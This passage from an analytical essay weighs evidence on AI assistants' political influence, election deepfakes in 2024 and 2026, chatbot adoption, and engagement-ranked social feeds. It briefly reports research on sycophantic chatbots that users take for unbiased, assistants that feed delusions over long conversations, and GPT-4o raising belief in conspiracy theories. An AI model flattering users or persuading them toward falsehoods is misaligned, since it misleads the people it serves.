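The evidence from real campaigns supports the sceptics. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In a later experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect.

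Simon and Altay draw on the work of the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are less gullible than is often assumed. He says that people compare a new claim with what they already believe, consider the reasons for it, and judge whether its source is competent and honest. Simon and Altay also cite a review of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false and that they doubted true news more often than they believed false news. If that also holds outside experiments, assistants may have fewer false beliefs to correct than optimists suppose, but they could still help by persuading people to accept accurate reports.

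Simon and Altay apply the same reasoning to people who grow attached to an AI companion. Research on couples suggests that people mostly choose partners who already share their politics, and it offers little evidence that partners persuade each other to change their views. Simon and Altay therefore see no reason to expect a chatbot to be more persuasive than a spouse.

Mercier's account implies that people will listen to sources that offer good arguments and have been right before, so a reliable assistant could still persuade them. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news, but they expect trust to grow as the models become more accurate. People can also misjudge a source, as when they mistake a sycophantic chatbot for an unbiased one.

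One of the sceptics' arguments has weakened since 2025. Simon and Altay pointed to early evidence that language models persuade mainly by supplying facts, which would put anyone promoting a falsehood at a disadvantage. Costello and colleagues have since found that GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it. The sceptical case now depends more on few people having such conversations than on people resisting persuasion when they do.

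### Alarm as a recurring pattern

The psychologist Amy Orben describes a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which the public and institutions overreact to each new technology and learn little from the last one. Research takes time, so opinions about a technology form before there is much evidence. Simon and Altay note that people feared radio would allow mass manipulation of opinion, and that some expected Photoshop to destroy trust in photographs. They add that technology companies benefit when people think their products are powerful, and that bold warnings attract more attention and funding than cautious ones.

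The pattern Orben describes is a good reason to distrust confident early alarm, but it can't show whether a particular alarm is mistaken. Some past fears may look exaggerated because people acted on them. Simon and Altay accept that warnings about AI may have helped prevent harm. Early enthusiasm also recurs, as the 2004 and 2010 surveys of internet experts showed.

### The predictions for 2024

The 2024 elections provide a test because many people predicted how AI would affect them. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations) of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences. Others warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In a survey of AI researchers cited by Simon and Altay, 79% were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation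 of public opinion.

Some forecasts were too vague to score. The computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that AI misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election", but added that nobody knew how much (Farid and McIsaac, 2024, *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*). This forecast would have been correct even if AI misinformation had misled only one voter.

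There were real incidents. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But AI made up only a small part of the false or viral content that researchers and fact-checkers examined. Simon and Altay collected these figures:

| Sample from the 2024 elections | Share involving AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
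| Fact-checked content in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms worldwide | Under 1% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by the organization Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| US election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had meaningfully affected the results.

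Slovakia's 2023 election comes closest to the feared scenario. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which the leading pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud, and his party lost. Nobody has measured the recording's effect, but the winning party finished about five percentage points ahead, and many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathized with Russia.

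These figures include only the fakes that somebody recognized, and a small share of false content could still do harm if it were unusually persuasive. Simon and Altay answer that a large effect would have shown up as a gap between the polls and the results. That argument is reasonable for an effect of five or ten points, but polls often miss by two or three, so they would not reveal a shift of half a point. Simon and Altay conclude only that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects.

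The sceptics deserve credit for foresight, because Simon and Altay published their doubts in 2023. But the 2024 record mostly concerns fakes that people spread to others, and it provides much less evidence about the answers people get when they ask an assistant.

Fear of AI also had an effect. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes how, after months of warnings about AI fakes, a false claim spread that photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris event were fake, even though thousands of people had seen the crowd.

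### The 2026 midterms

By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to People's Daily's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). More than 80% came from Republican campaigns or their allies, *The New York Times* reported (quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026)). This fits a forecast in Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) that one side would do most of the campaigning with AI.

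Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, took the surge to confirm the earlier fears. But Harvard's Ash Center reported that, as of late October, there were "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters". Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, quotes this finding and admits that his earlier warnings about deepfakes were too pessimistic.

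Both accounts can be right, since one describes what campaigns made and the other describes what voters believed. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports on a prominent deepfake that showed the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "Favorite Things". An ad like this can make a candidate look ridiculous even if nobody thinks it is real. The Ash Center's finding is limited because it predates election day, and because a fake that misled a few thousand people in a local race might never have become a standout story. Researchers have suggested that AI may matter more in smaller races, as Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* notes, and these races get less press coverage.

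The evidence on assistants was fairly reassuring. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarizes research presented just before the vote. Between 5% and 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political, and users asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for. Answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, but less often in Spanish. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, found that chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, sometimes including their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

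### A rough estimate

One can quantify the sceptics' argument about reach by multiplying the share of people assistants reach by the initial shift in those people's opinions and by the fraction of that shift that lasts. The product estimates how far assistants move average opinion.

The following inputs are illustrative. About 15% of American adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*. Suppose each of them has one conversation that moves their opinion of a candidate by 3 points on a 100-point scale, roughly what the chatbots in the 2024 American election experiment achieved, and that a third of the change persists:

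$$0.15\times 3\times\tfrac{1}{3}=0.15\text{ points}$$

| Scenario (illustrative) | Reach | Initial shift | Part that lasts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 15% | 3 points | One third | 0.15 points |
| Only people who ask about the election | 8% | 3 points | One third | 0.08 points |
| The whole shift lasts | 15% | 3 points | All | 0.45 points |
| AI search summaries count too | 77% | 3 points | One third | 0.77 points |
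| The most persuasive model tested | 15% | 15.9 points | One third | 0.80 points |
| Search summaries, at that model's strength | 77% | 15.9 points | One third | 4.1 points |

The 8% comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), and the 77% from *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). A short summary probably persuades people less than a conversation does, so the two rows that use 77% are more like upper limits than forecasts.

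No single change in the table raises the average to one point. A large effect would need both wide reach and strong persuasion, for example if a company or government made a widely used assistant argue for one side.

The starting estimate assumes that the assistant tries to persuade the user in every conversation, and always in the same direction, which raises it. If 60% of the conversations favoured one candidate and 40% the other, the net shift would fall to 0.03 points. But the estimate leaves out any influence that users have on people who never use an assistant, and it counts only one conversation per person.

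### What a small average can hide

An average change of 0.15 points could mean that everybody moved very slightly, or that 0.15% of adults, about 400,000 Americans, moved from one end of the scale to the other while nobody else changed. Simon and Altay would answer that the people most drawn to false content seek it out and would find it without AI. That may be true of someone who already wants proof of a conspiracy, but it is less convincing for users who gradually become delusional over long conversations with an agreeable assistant.

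Small shifts can also decide elections. If 0.15% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.3 percentage points, which is more than Joe Biden's margin in Georgia in 2020. A shift of 0.15 points in how people rate a candidate would probably change fewer votes. In so close a race, the weather or a local news story could also have been decisive, so it would be unfair to single out AI as the cause. A campaign would still have reason to pay for the advantage, although its opponents could buy the same tools.

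Growing use alone would not make the estimated effect large. The share of Americans who get news from chatbots rose from 9% to 15% in a year, but even if it reached 100%, the starting estimate would rise only to 1 point. For the effect to be much larger, each conversation would also have to become more persuasive. Mercier's account gives one reason this might happen, since people who find an assistant reliable on everyday questions may come to trust it on political ones.

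The sceptics' argument is weakest on slow change. Suppose the same 15% of people have a persuasive conversation every month for a year, and each conversation moves them 3 points in the same direction. If two thirds of the remaining shift fades every month, then a month after the last conversation each person will be only about 1.5 points from where they began, and the population average will have moved by about 0.23 points. If a third of each shift is instead permanent, each person will have moved 12 points and the average 1.8. An experiment that measures people's beliefs once, after a month, cannot distinguish between these cases.

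Sceptics can point to the voters who saw hundreds of ads over eight months and barely changed, and can argue that hearing an argument again has little effect on someone who has already heard it several times. Both points make the higher figure unlikely for ordinary campaigning. But voters know that a political ad is trying to win their vote, and research that Simon and Altay cite suggests that repeating a claim makes people believe it more only if they trust its source. After repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans became more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. People may come to trust an assistant they consult every day for work, health and homework in a way they don't trust a campaign ad.

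## How first users differ from later ones

Optimists, pessimists and sceptics all take their evidence about AI assistants from people who already use one or who agreed to talk to one for a study. If later users respond differently, any of the three could be wrong about the eventual effect. Social media has already spread from early users to later ones, and surveys and archived comments record parts of that shift.

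### Who joined social media, and when

Facebook opened first to Harvard undergraduates, then to students at a few selected colleges, students at many more, high-school pupils, the staff of some companies and, from late 2006, anyone (Hargittai, 2007, *Using Facebook vs MySpace*). Twitter was open to everyone from its launch in 2006, but people in technology and the press were prominent among its early users. Its users were never a majority of Americans. *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen* (Fulay and Roy, 2023) cites a survey which found that 23% of Americans used it in 2021.

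For social media as a whole, Perrin (2015), in *Social Media Usage*, combined 27 national surveys by Pew. These are the percentages of American adults who used at least one social networking site:

| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ | College graduates | High school or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 2006 | 11 | 41 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
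| 2008 | 25 | 63 | 27 | 9 | 2 | 29 | 20 |
| 2011 | 50 | 80 | 60 | 37 | 13 | 61 | 39 |
| 2015 | 65 | 90 | 77 | 51 | 35 | 76 | 54 |

The share of social media users who were under 30 rose and then fell. Under-30s make up a little over a fifth of American adults, so Pew's figures imply that they were somewhat over a third of users in 2005, at least three quarters in 2006 and under a third by 2015. The earliest figures are uncertain because so few of the people Pew surveyed used these sites. A forecaster who studied "the first users" would therefore have found quite different people depending on the year.

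Students' choice of site also varied with their ethnicity and their parents' education. In 2007 Hargittai surveyed a representative sample of 1,060 first-year students at the University of Illinois's Chicago campus. Among white students, 89% used at least one social network site, as did 86% of Hispanic students. But 83% of white students used Facebook, compared with 60% of Hispanic students, while 57% of white students and 73% of Hispanic students used MySpace. Students whose parents had not finished high school were more likely to use MySpace, and students with a parent who had a graduate degree were considerably less likely to. These differences remained after Hargittai adjusted for age, gender and time spent online.

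Hargittai doubted that taste in page design explained these differences. People used Facebook mostly to keep up with people they already knew, and a student whose school friends had not gone to college would have found few of them there. Her follow-up, *Popularity of Facebook and MySpace changes, but SES differences in use persist*, compared 2007 with 2009 and found that the social divide persisted as the sites' popularity changed.

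### Usenet's Septembers

Usenet, a network of discussion groups that dates from 1980, is an earlier and in some ways clearer case, because its software changed little while its users changed a lot. Most early users reached it through a university. Every September new students got accounts, broke the groups' customs and annoyed the regulars, who taught them the rules or drove them away. The groups then settled down until the next September.

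Regulars date the end of this cycle to September 1993, when newcomers began to arrive all year round. They usually blamed the internet provider America Online, which, according to *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016), did not connect until 1994. A constant stream of newcomers is harder to absorb than a yearly intake. Suppose newcomers need two months to learn a group's customs. If they all come in September, everyone knows the customs by December. If membership instead grows by 10% every month, about 17% of members are always still learning.

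The claim that an influx of newcomers ruined Usenet comes mostly from the regulars, who had reasons to be nostalgic. Kiene and colleagues studied NoSleep, a Reddit community for horror stories that took in a huge surge of newcomers and thrived. Readers there respond as if every story were true, so a newcomer who points out that a story is made up spoils it for everyone else. Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* that research of this kind suggests newcomers can change a community if its moderators do nothing to limit their impact.

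Koshy and colleagues then measured how far people adapt, using comments by about 84,000 users in 112 Reddit communities. In simplified form, their model gives the probability that a member writes a particular word $w$ as

$$p(w)=c\,p_{\text{group}}(w)+(1-c)\,p_{\text{past}}(w)$$

Here $p_{\text{group}}$ is how often the word occurs in the community's own language, $p_{\text{past}}$ is how often it occurs in the communities the person used the month before, and $c$ is the degree of conformity. If $c$ were 1, newcomers would write just like everyone else, and a change of users would not affect the community's language. If $c$ were 0, that language would only reflect the habits members brought with them. The mixed model predicted new comments best, though only modestly better than a model with full conformity. Both did far better than a model with no conformity.

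People can pick up a forum's slang without adopting its opinions, so their words are a rough guide to their beliefs. But Koshy and colleagues also cite earlier research that found newcomers tended to match the toxicity of whatever community they joined. Newcomers seem to do less harm than the Usenet regulars feared, at least where a community has customs and people who enforce them.

### New people, or the same people changed?

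The best evidence that later users changed political discussion also comes from Reddit. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, placed about 10,000 communities on a left–right scale based on which ones shared members, then tracked where people posted political comments. The share of these comments posted in far-left and far-right communities rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016. Reddit did little to personalize what people saw, so a new ranking formula is unlikely to explain the rise.

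Individual users rarely moved far. Before 2016, only about 2% to 3% shifted towards an extreme by a standard deviation or more over twelve months, and even at the peak only 11.3% did. People who commented on politics for the first time in 2016 wrote 38% of that year's political comments. Waller and Anderson calculated that polarization rose 2.17 times as much as it would have if these newcomers had been only as polarized as the 2015 average, so the newcomers account for roughly 54% of the rise. On average, their comments were about twice as far above the 2015 average as everyone else's.

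However, a "newcomer" in this analysis could have spent years on Reddit talking about football before turning to politics. Everyone else also shifted in the same months, and all of the shift was on the right. These patterns point to Donald Trump's campaign as much as to the ordinary spread of a website. A forecaster who avoided all three errors could still have missed the campaign's effect, because an election is not a change of users, product or scale.

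Fulay and Roy found something similar over a longer period, in 67 million tweets and 30 million Reddit comments about American politics from 2010 to 2023. Each new cohort of users was generally at least as hostile to the other side as the cohorts before it. But the Twitter users in the main sample followed at least ten politicians, so we can learn little from this finding about people who joined to follow a sports team.

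Comparing cohorts also makes it hard to tell whether early and later users were different kinds of people. Someone who joined Twitter in 2018 found a more hostile discussion, a redesigned feed and a more divided country, and a user from 2010 might have behaved the same way if they had joined then. Following the same accounts over time helps, but if the calmest members of a cohort leave, the average hostility of those who remain goes up even though nobody has changed. The product also affects who joins, since a feed that rewards quarrels will attract people who enjoy them.

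A change in who used the platforms probably caused some of the damage to political discussion online, including perhaps half of the damage on Reddit in 2016. It explains much less of the polarization among the wider public. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that polarization grew fastest among the oldest Americans, even though only 13% of people over 65 used social media in 2011.

### Who uses assistants

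In the first weeks after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the people who tweeted about it were most often software practitioners, academics and students, according to *I think this is the most disruptive technology* (2022). The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that about 80% of weekly users in early 2023 had traditionally male names. Research described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, found that workers were 1 percentage point less likely to use ChatGPT at work for each additional year of age. Users had also earned more than other workers before ChatGPT existed, which may mean that high achievers adopted it first.

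Some of these differences soon disappeared. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and the Harvard economist David Deming, estimates that about 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT by July 2025. Among users whose names indicated a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. People over 35 sent a growing share of messages in early 2026, although younger people still sent the most (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, 2026).

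Messages unrelated to work also grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a blog post about the study, reports that later cohorts sent only slightly more non-work messages than earlier ones. Most of the growth must therefore have come from existing users who found new things to ask, rather than from ordinary people joining after the programmers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) similarly reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried.

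Early evidence can mislead even if the users stay the same. A study of people in their first month with an assistant may miss habits they form by the sixth month.

For the United States, the best figures come from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February. About half (49%) used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. About a quarter used them every day. Social media had reached the same point in 2011, which allows a direct comparison:

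| Share of US adults who use it | Social media, 2011 | Chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50% | 49% |
| Ages 18–29 | 80% | 66% |
| Ages 30–49 | 60% | 61% |
| Ages 50–64 | 37% | 42% |
| Ages 65+ | 13% | 23% |

Chatbots reached that point in a little over three years and have spread more evenly across age groups, so the age mix of their users has less room to change than it did with social media. Gottfried and colleagues found that use still differed by income, with 66% of upper-income adults using chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults. Users also differ between products, as they did between Facebook and MySpace, which the overall figures don't show. Equal shares of men and women used ChatGPT, but 22% of men used Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 13% of women.

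Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives each use as a share of all adults. Dividing by the share who use chatbots at all shows what the users in each age group do with them:

| Among chatbot users | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use them daily | 47% | 56% | 45% | 30% |
| Search for information | 82% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
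| Get news | 23% | 28% | 31% | 35% |
| Get medical advice | 41% | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| Get emotional support or advice | 30% | 21% | 10% | 9% |
| Feel very or extremely confident using them | 47% | 38% | 29% | 26% |

These figures could be off by a few points, especially for the oldest group, because the published percentages are rounded. Older users are less confident and much less likely to seek emotional support, but if anything they are more likely to get news from a chatbot. If use spreads mainly among older people, assistants may come to matter more for news and less for companionship. But the people over 65 who use chatbots now are early adopters for their generation, and the 77% who don't use them may be quite different.

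Many people who don't use chatbots may never start. Among American non-users of all ages, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and about seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year. Only 21%, or about 11% of all adults, said they were at least somewhat likely to. If they all started and nobody else did, use would level off at around 60% of adults.

### Whether the kind of user changes the effect

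A change in who uses AI assistants makes a forecast less accurate only if different people respond differently, and some evidence suggests they do. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, while frequent users changed theirs less. People who already viewed AI favourably also reacted more strongly to a sycophantic assistant.

If trust makes people easier to persuade and experience makes them harder to persuade, the effect on later users depends on whether they have more trust or more experience. People who use chatbots more do not always trust them more. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, but 48% of them expect AI to harm society, a larger share than in any older group. They may question an assistant's answers more than older people who rarely use one. The surveys did not measure this, and someone can doubt AI's effect on society without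 doubting a particular answer.

There is much less evidence on education, age and political knowledge, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose a trial assigns half of its $N$ participants to an assistant, and that their scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error of the average effect, which measures its uncertainty, is

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Now divide the participants into two equal groups, such as those with and without a degree. The difference between the two groups' effects has a standard error of

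$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N/2}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

which is twice as large. A researcher who wants to detect a difference half the size of the average effect, with the same certainty, needs 16 times as many people. For a trial like the British comparison of assistants with web search, which had 1,147 participants, that would mean more than 18,000. The persuasion study in *Science* was far larger than this, but it did not test ordinary use.

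The experiments have one advantage over usage data, which is that they pay people to take part, including some who would never have opened an assistant on their own. They therefore depend less on early adopters than Williams's reflections on his own use or the 2004 experts' reflections on theirs. But they can't show whether a reluctant participant would ever have asked an assistant anything outside the experiment.

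### What this means for each forecast

That limit matters most to the optimists. Their experiments show that assistants can correct false beliefs, including those of people who are nothing like a curious academic. Less informed people may even gain more from each answer, because they have more mistakes to correct. But they may also check less. Suppose a well-informed user asks an assistant about 50 doubtful claims a year and was wrong about 10% of them, while a less informed user asks about 5 and was wrong about 40%. Even if the assistant is always right and both users always believe it, the first user corrects five beliefs and the second only two. (These numbers are invented, but they show that a larger effect per conversation can go with a smaller effect per year.)

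Pessimists, by contrast, may be generalizing from heavy or vulnerable users. If the people prone to heavy use tend to start early, their share of all users will shrink as others join. But if heavy use is a habit that grows with time, later users will develop it too. OpenAI's finding that people send more messages after six months suggests that habit plays some part. The estimate of how often conversations with Claude distort a user's view of reality also comes from an unusual group. In the Pew survey, only 6% of American adults used Claude, and the share was 10% among those under 30 and 1% among those over 65. We do not know whether a broader population would have a higher or lower rate of distortion. Older people seek emotional support from chatbots less often, but an isolated person who does so may have nobody else to ask.

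Unlike newcomers to Usenet and Reddit, new users of an assistant don't appear in anyone else's conversation, so they can't spoil it for others, but they also have no experienced users to learn from. Someone who joins a strict forum soon learns that claims need sources, whereas someone alone with an assistant may never see how a careful user checks an answer. The good habits of early adopters may therefore spread less easily than they did in well-run communities.

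Half of American adults already use AI assistants, so differences between early and later users seem to be a smaller problem for forecasts about assistants than they were for forecasts about social media in 2005. They are still a serious problem for forecasts that rely on the author's own experience, and for forecasts about countries where few people use assistants.

### Data that would settle it

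Company data alone cannot answer the question. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the OpenAI paper, studies conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It notes that companies infer users' demographics from their names and publish only summary statistics, which outsiders can't reanalyse. OpenAI's published figures show whether people are asking for information, getting a task done or expressing themselves, but not what they believed before or after the conversation.

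A better study would recruit people who do not use assistants, test their knowledge, and offer a random half of them free access and some help getting started. A year later, researchers would test everyone again. Not everybody who got the offer would take it up, and some of the others would start on their own, so the effect on the people whom the offer persuaded to start is

$$\frac{\text{difference in average scores between the two halves}}{\text{difference in the share who use an assistant}}$$

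If the offer raised use from 10% to 40% and average accuracy by 0.03 SD, the effect on people who used an assistant because of the offer would be 0.03/0.30, or 0.1 SD. This assumes that the offer affects accuracy only by getting people to use an assistant.

Researchers could run the trial separately among people who say they might soon start using an assistant and people who say they never will. For comparison, they could pay a random half of current users to stop for a few months. If the effects were similar in all three groups, forecasters could largely ignore changes in who uses the product, at least for that version of it. The researchers would need a large sample and would have to begin soon, because each year more of the participants who aren't offered an assistant will start using one on their own.

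## What engagement ranking did to social media

Between 2006 and 2018, the large platforms repeatedly changed how they chose which posts to show, so what users saw would have changed even if the same people had stayed on social media throughout. Most of the early judgments about online debate came before the most important of these changes.

| Date | Change | Judgments already on record |
|---|---|---|
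| 2006 | Facebook gathers friends' activity into a News Feed | Sunstein's *Republic.com*; Pew's 2004 survey |
| 2009 | Facebook adds the like button, Twitter adds the retweet button, and Facebook makes a feed ranked by popularity the default | Benkler's account of bloggers' links; the 2008 answers on tolerance |
| 2012 | YouTube suggests videos by time watched instead of clicks | The 2010 survey, in which 76% expected the internet to make people smarter |
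| 2016 | Twitter puts selected tweets first | Shirky's essay and the first commentary on the Arab uprisings |
| 2018 | Facebook ranks posts by "meaningful social interactions" | The 2017 finding that polarization grew most among the oldest Americans |

### The feed from 2006 to 2018

Before 2006, Facebook users had to visit their friends' profiles one at a time to see what was new. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* describes how the News Feed's designers expected people to love it, but groups protesting against it grew to millions of members. The protest spread so fast partly because the News Feed showed it to users. Users soon spent much more time on the site, so their first reaction was a poor guide to what they would do.

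According to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign*, an algorithm selected friends' most interesting activity for Facebook's News Feed from the start, but by March 2009 Facebook had turned the feed into a real-time stream. Ranking returned that October. Facebook's *Simplifying the Stream* (2009) told developers that the News Feed would now favour popular items, judged partly by how many people had liked or commented on them. A separate Live Feed would show recent posts.

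Twitter's retweet button also dates from 2009. Chris Wetherell, who led the team that built it, thought it would "elevate voices from under-represented communities", as The Standard quotes him. He told BuzzFeed News that when he watched the first Twitter mob use it, he thought, "We might have just handed a 4-year-old a loaded weapon." He had hoped for much the same thing as the optimists in Pew's surveys, although he knew the product far better than they did.

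Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading or sexualized thumbnails. To fix this, YouTube began favouring videos that kept people watching. It argued that people who watched more were happier with what they had found, and that the change would create more revenue for its partners. But people may also watch for a long time because a video is hard to turn off. Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube's executives later began talking about rewarding "responsibility" as well.

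Twitter introduced its ranked feed as an option in February 2016, but within weeks it planned to turn the feed on for everyone who did not opt out. A Twitter engineer said that people who used it tweeted and retweeted more, "which is great for everyone" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines*). This increase in activity could not establish whether people's conversations had improved.

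Facebook changed its News Feed in 2018 with the stated aim of making it more about connecting with people and less about consuming media alone (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*).

### How a feed scores a post

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute paper on how platforms build feeds, pieced together the 2018 method from Facebook's public statements and leaked documents. For each post that Facebook could show a user, software predicts how likely that user is to like it, comment on it or reshare it. The predictions rely mainly on how similar people reacted to similar posts. Engineers choose a weight $w_k$ for each kind of reaction $k$. The software multiplies each predicted probability $p_k$ by its weight and adds up the results:

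$$S=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

It then adjusts the score for how close the user is to the author and sorts the posts from highest to lowest, with some changes for variety.

Suppose two posts describe a city's new bus fares. One explains them accurately, and the other falsely and angrily claims that the council is punishing pensioners. A feed ranks the posts by engagement, using invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 20 for a reshare.

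| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a reshare | Score if all weights are 1 | Score with the weights above | Score if the reshare weight falls to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.215 |
| Angry | 4% | 5% | 2% | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

With equal weights, the accurate post narrowly comes first because more people like it. When comments and reshares count for more, the angry post scores more than twice as high. The formula doesn't measure accuracy, and a comment that corrects the false claim counts as much as one that agrees with it.

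Facebook's real weights followed a similar pattern. In 2018 a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 Facebook realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the comment weight high. In the example, the same cut lowers both scores but increases the angry post's lead, from 2.4 times the accurate post's score to 2.7 times. Narayanan suspects that Facebook's correction backfired in a similar way, though the leaked documents are too incomplete to confirm it.

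Companies rank posts by reactions largely because reactions are easy to measure. Software can record within seconds whether someone commented on a post, but it has no comparable way to record whether the post left them better informed.

### Writing for the score

Authors can see which of their posts do well, and many adapt. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer for Fox News who said the team deliberately posted divisive material to get comments. He also cites research suggesting that American politicians became less civil on Twitter because rude posts got more attention. YouTube creators were within months changing the length of their videos to suit the new formula, often based on a mistaken idea of how it worked.

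When posters adapt to a ranked feed, they also affect people who never use it. After Twitter began ranking its feed in 2016, London's transport authority announced that it would post fewer minor alerts, because followers would see them out of order (Fortune (2016)). Passengers who kept the chronological feed lost those alerts too.

The same thing can happen with anger. Suppose that 20% of political posts are angry when everyone has a chronological feed, and that ranking raises the share people see to 26%. Authors notice and write more of them, until 35% of all posts are angry and the ranked feed shows 41%. A researcher who now moves one user back to a chronological feed will see the share fall from 41% to 35% and conclude that ranking adds 6 points, when it has really added 21. (These numbers are invented.)

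Companies can also use ranking to discourage bad posts. In 2014 Facebook began demoting articles that people clicked on but quickly left, and misleading headlines became much less common, according to the Associated Press's *A look at Facebook's changes over the years in what you see* (2018).

### Angrier posts that users did not want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of Twitter's ranking for 806 American users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

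The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 SD, and left readers feeling 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents.

Overall, people said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. This is evidence against the defence that ranking gives people what they want. In internal tests at Twitter, the ranked feed had made people spend more time on the site, so people can react to political posts they would rather not see.

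Asking users what they want would only partly solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry and hostile. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had already selected half of them, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

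The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet, so the study offers little evidence of what they believed a month later.

### Taking the ranked feed away

The experiments that Meta and outside academics ran during the 2020 American election measured lasting attitudes. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), researchers moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but over three months the researchers detected no significant change in their political knowledge, their positions on issues or their dislike of the other party and its supporters (affective polarization).

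People with a chronological feed saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. If some of these changes improved people's beliefs and others worsened them, the effects may have partly cancelled out.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the ranked feed but reduced how much like-minded content it showed. Among 23,377 users, they cut the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54% to 36% for three months. None of their eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the data ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Users also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw, so part of the attraction to such posts came from the users.

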